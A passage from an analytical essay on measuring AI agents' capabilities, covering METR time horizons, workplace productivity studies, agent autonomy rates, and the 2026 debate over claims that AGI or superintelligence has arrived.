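| METR's measurement | 27 minutes | Not reported |

The 99% column matters most to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, and it is the least certain. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Ord points out that curves fitting the existing data about equally well can give 99% horizons that differ twentyfold.

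Ord's new conclusion may also be wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same kind of curve as a falling risk. Repeated runs can help to distinguish the two explanations. If the risk is constant, an agent should succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in a single run of a two-hour task. If the risk falls during the task, it should succeed in both no more often than that, and usually less often. In METR's original data, all five frontier models succeeded in both more often, which counts against a falling risk. With METR's newer set of tasks, the result depends on how the human times were obtained. The test also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer. The agents may therefore become more likely to fail as they go on,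 or human time may be a poor guide to what models find difficult.

### The newest horizons and METR's doubts

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons on a larger set of tasks, which raised Opus 4.5's by 11 per cent. This set also soon proved too easy for the next Claude models. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to set an upper limit. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." From May, METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

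On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These capabilities are nevertheless getting harder to measure, partly because someone has to design week-long tasks and establish how long people need for them.

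Critics have more basic objections. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued in May that a 50 per cent standard doesn't measure reliability. That is a good reason not to treat the horizon as the length of job an office can hand over. But METR's 80 per cent horizons have grown at about the same rate from a lower level, so the objection doesn't account for the growth. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative sample of people and that the tasks are artificial. METR acknowledges much of the second point. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, and agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole.

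### Code written and software finished

Evidence from workplaces avoids some of these problems. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers thought afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Prompting the tools and checking their output probably took up much of the time saved on writing code.

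That trial used tools from early 2025, and METR could not simply repeat it with newer ones. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes two obstacles. Developers were holding back work that they expected AI to speed up, which excluded the tasks where AI might help most. Many also had agents working on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer measured their productivity. The 19 per cent slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025, and no equally reliable figure exists for those of late 2026.

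Faster coding may not bring finished software much sooner. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a matching rise in downloads. For example, if writing code made up 36 per cent of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while the other work took as long as before, releases would rise by about 30 per cent. People would still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users.

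A tool can have a large effect without replacing anyone. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's report on the eleven weeks it spent at Anthropic in autumn 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although staff said they used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, employees put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and the 2025 trial shows why. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

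### How often people have to step in

OpenAI has published more about its agents' everyday work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A November update with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, estimated how often agents succeeded on their own:

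| Researchers' tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

By the earlier formula, an agent that completes 35 per cent of six-hour tasks saves time if a researcher can check each result in under about two hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so checking may take a while.

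OpenAI acknowledges that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate. Success also varied by task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. A researcher who knows this can delegate the monitoring and write the serving code themselves, but a system meant to replace the researcher would have to do both.

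In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the entrepreneur and writer Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's graph badly overstates what agents can do in real work. He estimates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's tests gave horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

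Part of this gap comes from the unit of measurement. METR counts the time a newcomer needs, and by one estimate that Naam cites, an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave a three- to fourfold gap, which messier tasks could explain. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This is compatible with the sharp rise in success on longer tasks, because if agents keep failing at a few kinds of work, even short tasks of those kinds will hold the 80% horizon down while the average improves.

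Consistency also matters in an office, where a model will be given the same kinds of task every day. ShellBench, a test of everyday errands involving email, calendars and receipts, ran each task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the best performer, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In 79.5 per cent of attempts at one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school.

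### Work without an answer key

METR's November update included research tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same systems could complete a week of well-defined programming, and a similar model had just helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

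*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) found a similar divide in two case studies. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers turned out much the same. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that the agents found it harder to choose what to do and recognise a good result than to write the code.

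A task with a clear score can still require ideas. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and anyone can measure the time. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement, though it stressed how uncertain the figure was. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent on budgets of up to $10,000. Agents were cheaper than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 across six models. The project's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas usable in principle, but considered many of them unoriginal. Stronger models have come out since.

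AI agents have begun to contribute ideas to some of OpenAI's research, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, but said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 in conversation with Codex. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Others complained that agents lack "research taste", which is hard to train because it can't be graded automatically.

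Prose has the same problem. In its Thanksgiving issue, thezvi judged that AI systems "remain remarkably bad" at writing and quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had given models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and asked them to predict what came next. They wrote better when asked to predict the text than when asked to write it, because asking them to write brought out their mannerisms. That suggests a problem of elicitation, like those GPT-3's early users had. Piper found Astra by far the best at the writing itself, while the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks praised the writing of Google's Gemini Neon.

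A more intelligent model isn't necessarily more useful for this sort of work. A week later, thezvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but found that it had become less useful in many ways, and still relied mostly on Claude Opus 5.5. These are the impressions of a few heavy users, and others may disagree.

### Learning on the job

A new clerk also makes mistakes and needs supervision, but usually needs less of it after six months. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025) that language models can't learn on the job in this way. He had used them for tasks such as tidying transcripts, and they did a passable job, but he had no way to coach them to do better. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away, and writing down what went wrong for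 the next student, who has never played either.

If the office has an unwritten filing rule that affects five complaints a day, a clerk may need only one correction, but an agent that retains nothing between sessions will need about 1,250 in a working year of 250 days.

Developers can teach the rule by training the next model on it, but this takes a lot of work. The computer scientist Andrew Ng describes progress as piecemeal in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. To improve a model's knowledge of a niche in healthcare or finance, researchers find or generate large amounts of text about it, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and rephrase the rest. To teach it to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. People learn a far wider range of tasks from much less text and practice. Ng still expects rapid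 progress, because the piecemeal improvements add up and models generalise to some extent.

Developers have taught language models one valuable task after another, but people chose each task and prepared the training material. An employer usually wants someone who can work out what to learn and then learn it.

One reply is that a model can learn from a long prompt without changing its weights. A million-token prompt has room for 5,000 short complaints and their corrections, at roughly 200 tokens per pair. Such a prompt may work better than training in some respects, since models could infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact was in the prompt but not when they had learned it by fine-tuning. But the model has to pick out the relevant examples and read the prompt again for every new task.

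An easier solution is to give the agent a memory. It can save a note after each correction and look it up the next time, so it might need only one correction to learn the unwritten filing rule. A thousand copies of the agent can then use the same note, an advantage no human trainee has. Patel's objection still applies to skills that are hard to put into words, and a note helps only if somebody noticed the mistake and described it correctly.

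After the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further, claiming that the obstacles to models greatly surpassing people in every field are now "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" rather than intelligence (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). By plumbing he means the infrastructure that connects a model to its work. He argues that most jobs, including AI research, are far less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

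Some evidence suggests that a model's performance depends partly on the software around it. In ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 per cent with one set of software tools and 38.1 per cent with another, though the choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of tools. A capable model can also do badly when it lacks context. GDPx, a November 2026 test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, simulates long assignments in which a model has to find the facts, in one case among about 2,000 files on a company takeover. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports a best overall score of 12 per cent, with nearly every model scoring zero in finance and law. Better search tools and more knowledge of the field might raise those scores considerably.

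But Wang's list includes what Patel and Ng say models are bad at acquiring. People also start new jobs without the know-how, and we normally count how quickly they pick it up as part of their intelligence. Missing infrastructure also doesn't explain why METR's staff found none of the models' test designs useful. Wang may be right that developers can fill in the gaps one field at a time, but as long as they have to, the models still depend on people to learn new work.

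## Claims that general intelligence has arrived, 2023–2026

In 2026, while developers were still training models for one kind of work after another, several prominent people announced that artificial general intelligence had arrived. They rarely explained what they meant by the term. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, recalls introducing it to research through the title of a 2005 book and admits that it still has no accepted definition.

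### Four definitions

Most claims that AGI exists rely on broad performance. AGI in this sense is a system that can do almost all the mental tasks a person can, so success at many different kinds of task would be evidence for it, no matter how much training each one took.

Chollet defines general intelligence in terms of learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". Testing for AGI by this definition requires unfamiliar tasks and a measure of how much experience the system needed to learn them.

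OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Direct evidence of that would be jobs that AI does without people stepping in, and test scores are only indirect evidence. OpenAI's own agents are still well short of this, having completed 35 per cent of the longer research tasks by themselves in October.

The fourth definition compares AI with a profile of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper separates general intelligence from economic value, since a narrow product like the iPhone can also earn billions.

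A system could meet one definition and fail another. For example, a system that learned as fast as a person but had not yet learned anything would satisfy only Chollet's.

### Scoring GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists have built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

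| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability consists of narrower skills that are scored separately. GPT-5 got 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning. It got full marks for deduction (2 points), working out what other people believe (2) and planning (1), but only 2 of the 4 points for induction and none for adaptation, which means discovering an unstated sorting rule from feedback on one's guesses.

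Weighting the scores differently would not change the total much. GPT-5 would score 63 per cent (44 of 70 points) if vision, hearing and speed were left out, and 52 per cent if memory storage counted twice. The method of combining the scores matters far more. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts. If we took this literally and multiplied the ten scores, both models would get zero, because neither could store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the sum can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile with it.

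Hendrycks and colleagues also refuse to count workarounds, such as a long prompt in place of memory or a search engine in place of accurate recall. Developers use both to help agents that can't learn on the job. They are right that a long prompt becomes expensive and unwieldy over weeks of work. But a person with a poor memory and a good diary may still do a job well, and an employer would give credit for the diary even though a psychologist testing the person's memory wouldn't allow it.

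Full marks require mastery of every area tested, so many graduates would presumably fall short. The tests also leave out physical skills. Still, the definition has the great advantage that a model can fail it, and anyone can see which areas it failed in.

### "Sparks" in 2023

The first widely discussed claim came in "Sparks of AGI", a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers with early access to GPT-4. Goertzel points out that finding sparks of AGI in a model is a weaker claim than calling the model an AGI. GPT-4 later scored 27, with zero for on-the-spot reasoning, which suggests that the evidence supported a claim of "sparks" but not much more.

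Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep neural networks, called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. Goertzel argued that they were still narrow systems, and that users failed to notice because people have written about such a wide range of tasks online. His claim is hard to test because whether a task falls within that range depends on how it is described. For example, the web before 2026 contained many proofs but none of the Riemann hypothesis, so proving it would be a familiar task if described as writing a proof, but a new one if described as proving that hypothesis.

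Also in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford published an essay announcing that AGI was already here. Agüera y Arcas explained to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that he treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general, even though they were barely articulate, because people could ask them to do almost anything. This use of the word is coherent, but it would make GPT-3 an AGI despite all the everyday problems it got wrong, so an employer learns very little from hearing that a system is AGI in this sense.

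### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist made the most careful case so far. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, answered yes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence means sufficient breadth and depth of mental ability. It has no sharp threshold, but people clearly have it and pocket calculators clearly don't.
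2. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they behave, converse and solve problems. We don't look inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current language models can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through text alone, and they perform like experts in several fields. We ask less than that of individual people.
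5. The things models lack are either unnecessary for general intelligence or missing in people too.
6. Therefore, current language models have general intelligence.

Critics attacked nearly every step. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy website Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues begin with a more demanding definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Yet they call the objection that models have no body anthropocentric, even though their own definition refers to humans. An alien who communicated only by radio might be very intelligent and still be unable to do much of what people do. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) points out a similar slip, from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

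The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour. In principle, a large enough look-up table could hold a suitable reply to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table is physically impossible. To cover every message of 1,000 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, it would need about 10¹⁴³¹ entries, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that this doesn't affect his argument, which is only that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being that large, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

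Maudlin's better argument is that we should use everything we know about how a system produces its answers. A correct answer is weaker evidence of reasoning if the same question and answer were in the training data, a concern that usually doesn't apply to people. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly objects that it is circular to judge a system by the tests that guided its design. This objection weakens the evidence from the Turing test, because developers deliberately train models to write like people. It hardly affects a test built from new problems, and Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't.

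The weakest step is the claim that general intelligence requires nothing that models lack. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models learn slowly by pointing out that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but learning an unfamiliar job is itself a mental task that people can do, so by their own starting definition, slow learning should count against a model. They also excuse models' false statements because people have false memories. One participant in the *Daily Nous* discussion replied that a professor can usually tell you which answers she is unsure about. A tester could measure how often people and models are wrong, and how well each can identify its own errors.

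### What would change either side's mind?

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues confuse high scores with general intelligence. They write that researchers originally used the term AGI for flexible competence that holds up in new situations. Good test results don't establish that a model has this competence, partly because developers train models on the tests or on similar material.

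In a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. They often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was explicit in the text. Anyone could repeat the study with a new model to check for this failure. Developers might also be able to train models to avoid it by penalising confident errors, as Kalai and colleagues propose.

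Quattrociocchi and colleagues also make a claim in their reply that is harder to test. They say that similar behaviour alone provides no insight into whether the process behind it supports judgement or reliable generalisation. Read strictly, this means a model could start withholding judgement exactly as people do, and this would still be no evidence that its underlying process supports judgement. Their example is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they had never seen. We don't conclude that pigeons reason like us, mainly because they fail at so many other things, but those failures are also evidence from behaviour. The example supports testing more widely, and gives little support to the idea that behaviour can't settle the matter.

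Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a report that few firms earn a meaningful return from it. The forecast is not observed data, and firms can fail to profit from a capable tool.

Marcus has been more specific elsewhere. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which sets out a numerical score. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage also proposed ten very different tasks, and said success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. A future model's results could prove him wrong by these standards, which is mostly not true of the reply in *Nature*.

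Chen and colleagues' claim is also hard to test. Their argument rules out some systems, such as a chess program and presumably a language model that could chat but not calculate, but they have an answer for almost every weakness that current models have. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, an ability that nearly all people use every day. If that doesn't count against general intelligence, it is hard to see which failure would. They could make the claim testable by listing mental tasks that ordinary people can do and stating how many a model may fail.

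### ARC-AGI-3 and its two set-ups

The next claims followed the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said AGI had arrived. The best independent evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that ARC Prize had launched in March.

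A player gets no instructions. It has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal from what happens, and plan a way to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a system that tries everything until something works does badly. ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public, and reports that humans can solve every game, though this does not mean that every person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

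Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The model was the same, but the two set-ups kept different information between moves. OpenAI found in July that the Standard set-up discarded the private reasoning the model writes before each move and kept only a record of the moves with brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the set-up dropped the oldest part as well. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn from what was left of the record. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning and summarises a long history instead of cutting it off.

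| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and reasoning turned off than without the adapter at the maximum reasoning setting. Most of the difference between the two headline scores must therefore come from what the model could remember, and very little from how long it reasoned. It isn't clear why the adapter helped so much with reasoning off, when there should have been little private reasoning to keep. The summaries may have mattered more than the retained reasoning, or the setting may not have switched reasoning off completely.

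Many people, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW later explained that Sol's score came from the standard set-up. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent, which is still a large improvement in a few months. Sol had also benefited from a better memory, with OpenAI's two settings raising its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

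Both scores are useful. The standard set-up treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, which Astra did not. But human players did not have to forget their reasoning after every move, so the adapter gives a better idea of how well the system OpenAI sells can learn an unfamiliar game. With the adapter, at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way, but that prediction failed within six months.

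ARC Prize nevertheless says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The efficiency score counts only the actions within a game, not what the model learned in training. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Astra keeps what it learns about a game in the conversation, not in its weights, so a near-perfect score does not show that it could build up skills over months in a job.

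### The AGI Society's assessment

On 10 September, a week after the release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the public evidence on Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed, including Turing's, robot tests, and the ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage. Neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition or a standard of evidence. The society used many tests because, as it acknowledged, none is generally accepted.

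It found evidence for several parts of general intelligence but none for others, because nobody had tested Astra on them. Its only Turing test results came from earlier GPT models. Astra's scores ranged from 97.6 per cent on the hardest FrontierMath problems to 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

The society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which a more capable internal model had produced and Astra had only helped to formalise and check. The warning applies to much of the public debate, which can treat one company's mathematics, another's coding and a third's robotaxis as the work of a single AI. An economy could use many specialised systems without any of them being general.

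The assessment shows that Huang's claim lacked support, but it doesn't show that the claim was false, because an untested ability may still exist. Requiring a system to pass every proposed test would also set a very hard standard. Some of the tests need a robot body, which a defender of Astra could reasonably call irrelevant to its intelligence. Agüera y Arcas would not require any of them, because he thinks generality arrived with the first large language models.

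Goertzel, who had tried Astra himself, told Musser that it did only what he could do, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. An AI can be at human level without doing anything Goertzel can't, so his first remark is not an objection to the claim of human-level AI. The lack of a creative spark could be an objection if someone specified how to recognise one.

### Superintelligence and the driving test

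According to NDTV, Elon Musk said in November that the Riemann proof showed superintelligence had arrived, and welcomed the world to the "Singularity", the supposed point at which AI begins to advance beyond human control or prediction. This was a much larger claim than Brockman's or Huang's, because superintelligence usually means an AI far better than people in virtually every field.

Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for a similar view, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He considers proving the hypothesis the greatest intellectual feat in history, and concludes that AI has now exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major field. This would follow if all mental tasks lay on one scale of difficulty, so that anything able to do the hardest could do the rest. But GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and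 zero for storing memories, which suggests that mental tasks don't lie on one scale. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility of models that solve the toughest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

The proof has the advantage as evidence that nobody can accuse enthusiasts of picking the test after seeing the result. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. But a warning sign of danger is different from a test of generality, because a narrow system could also be dangerous.

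LeCun answered Musk with examples from the physical world. He said most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while AI companies with billions of hours of driving data still have no level 5 car, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without special training, or even to what a cat can do.

One user replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is a fair correction, but 17 years of waking life come to about 100,000 hours, and a billion hours is still 10,000 times as many. Another user objected that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying passengers. Such services do exist, and the AGI Society lists studies that compare the crash rates of Waymo's cars with those of human drivers. But the services operate in limited areas, so they don't meet LeCun's standard. A third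 user admitted mocking ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", and thought LeCun's remark would age as badly. It may, although the disappearance of one failure is weak evidence that another will disappear.

The importance of the objection depends on the definition of AGI. It is strong against a claim of AGI in the economic sense, because much paid work is physical, and against a claim in Chollet's sense, because people learn to drive quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical skills, though their tests of vision and spatial memory cover some of what a driver needs. Chen and colleagues would dismiss the objection, arguing that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not make him less intelligent. That is a good reason not to require physical ability, but a weaker reason to ignore driving, since much of the difficulty of driving lies in predicting what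 other road users will do.

LeCun's examples also involve different systems from Claude, which helped with the proof. A perfect self-driving car would not make Claude more general, and the failures of today's self-driving cars are only indirect evidence about Claude. A direct test would have Claude drive a car, at least in a simulator.

### Does needing a mathematician rule out AGI?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He argued that AGI would not have needed a human mathematician to guide the work, and he thinks current AI could not have found the proof by itself.

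Alpöge's account of how he steered the early work supports part of this. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who described Alpöge and Claude as a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. It is unknown whether Claude could have finished the proof without human guidance, because nobody has reported an attempt to get it from Claude alone.

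Even if Marcus is right about that, his conclusion doesn't follow under every definition of general intelligence. A well-educated adult could not prove the Riemann hypothesis even with unlimited guidance, so a model's need for guidance doesn't show that it falls below that level. Professional mathematicians also rely on each other's ideas. The argument is stronger against Musk, because a system far beyond people in every field should not need a person to choose its approach.

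Marcus's case is stronger without the appeal to guidance. One proof, however difficult, is evidence of depth in one field, and both *A Definition of AGI* and the comment in *Nature* also require breadth. The kind of help Alpöge gave also matters, because he recognised which idea was worth pursuing, and METR's staff had just found models poor at a similar sort of judgement when asking them to design new tests.

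## How overestimated ability feeds the pursuit of general intelligence

Marcus accepted the Riemann proof but denied that general intelligence had arrived. He and other critics argue that so many people expect it soon because they think fluent text shows understanding, and then see each success as a step on a continuous path to general intelligence. In the critics' account, this forecast attracts money and political support, and people who depend on the money have reason to present the next result favourably. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this account than for others.

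### Fluent text and hopeful names

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning users' statements into questions. Some users responded as if it understood them, and the tendency to credit programs with human abilities became known as the ELIZA effect. In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society, quoted by R&D World, Marcus called language models "deeply flawed imitators that are preying on the Eliza effect". Kahn (2022), in *Generative A.I. is fun. Just don't assume it will lead to AGI*, had already reported Marcus's concern that the models were good enough on the surface to fool people but then failed in unexpected ways.

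Experts are also susceptible to the ELIZA effect. Kahn mentions a Google researcher who became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers are better evidence than this single case, since they had trouble telling ChatGPT from weaker models that had copied its style. But the ELIZA effect can only distort judgements that people make by reading a model's text. It can't make Lean's kernel accept a false proof or make faulty code pass its tests. It therefore explains inflated opinions of chatbots much better than it explains the mathematical results of 2026.

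Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes a related mistake in how researchers name things. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming part of a program after the ability one hopes it has. A programmer who calls the main loop "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" and then trying to persuade somebody that G0034 understands anything. Mitchell points out that tests are given hopeful names too. When programs beat crowd workers on a "reading comprehension" test, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although the test covered only a narrow part of reading and programs could often succeed by using shortcuts. The name ARC-AGI-3 could similarly lead people to mistake success on the test for general intelligence.

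### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that any improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress along a continuum that ends in AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples are claims that the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 were steps towards a new era or general intelligence.

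How much a success should count can be put in terms of odds. Let H be the hypothesis that current methods lead to general intelligence, and E a new success. Then

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Monkeys climb trees whether or not anyone will ever reach the moon, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a monkey's climb is no evidence that anyone will. If a success is 90 per cent likely when H is true and 60 per cent likely when it is false, the ratio is 1.5, and someone who gave H a 20 per cent chance should raise it to about 27 per cent. Ten independent successes of this kind would raise it to about 94 per cent. But successes in mathematics and programming are far from independent, because training on checkable tasks could account for all of them.

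Dreyfus was right that one success is weak evidence about the whole path. But the comparison with the monkey has become less fair, because language models have kept improving at many tasks with the same general methods. Mitchell reports that Dreyfus saw common sense as the obstacle that kept breaking the supposed continuum. Many of GPT-3's everyday blunders disappeared without anyone programming common sense into its successors, so it was at least a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. His objection is stronger for work without an answer key, where progress has been slower and harder to measure.

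### From forecasts to policy and money

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Hanna and Bender, the linguist behind the octopus argument, call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that is somehow supposed to bring endless abundance. They argue that claims of AGI are a cover for abandoning the current social contract and help technology companies collect capital and public money without being accountable for how they use it.

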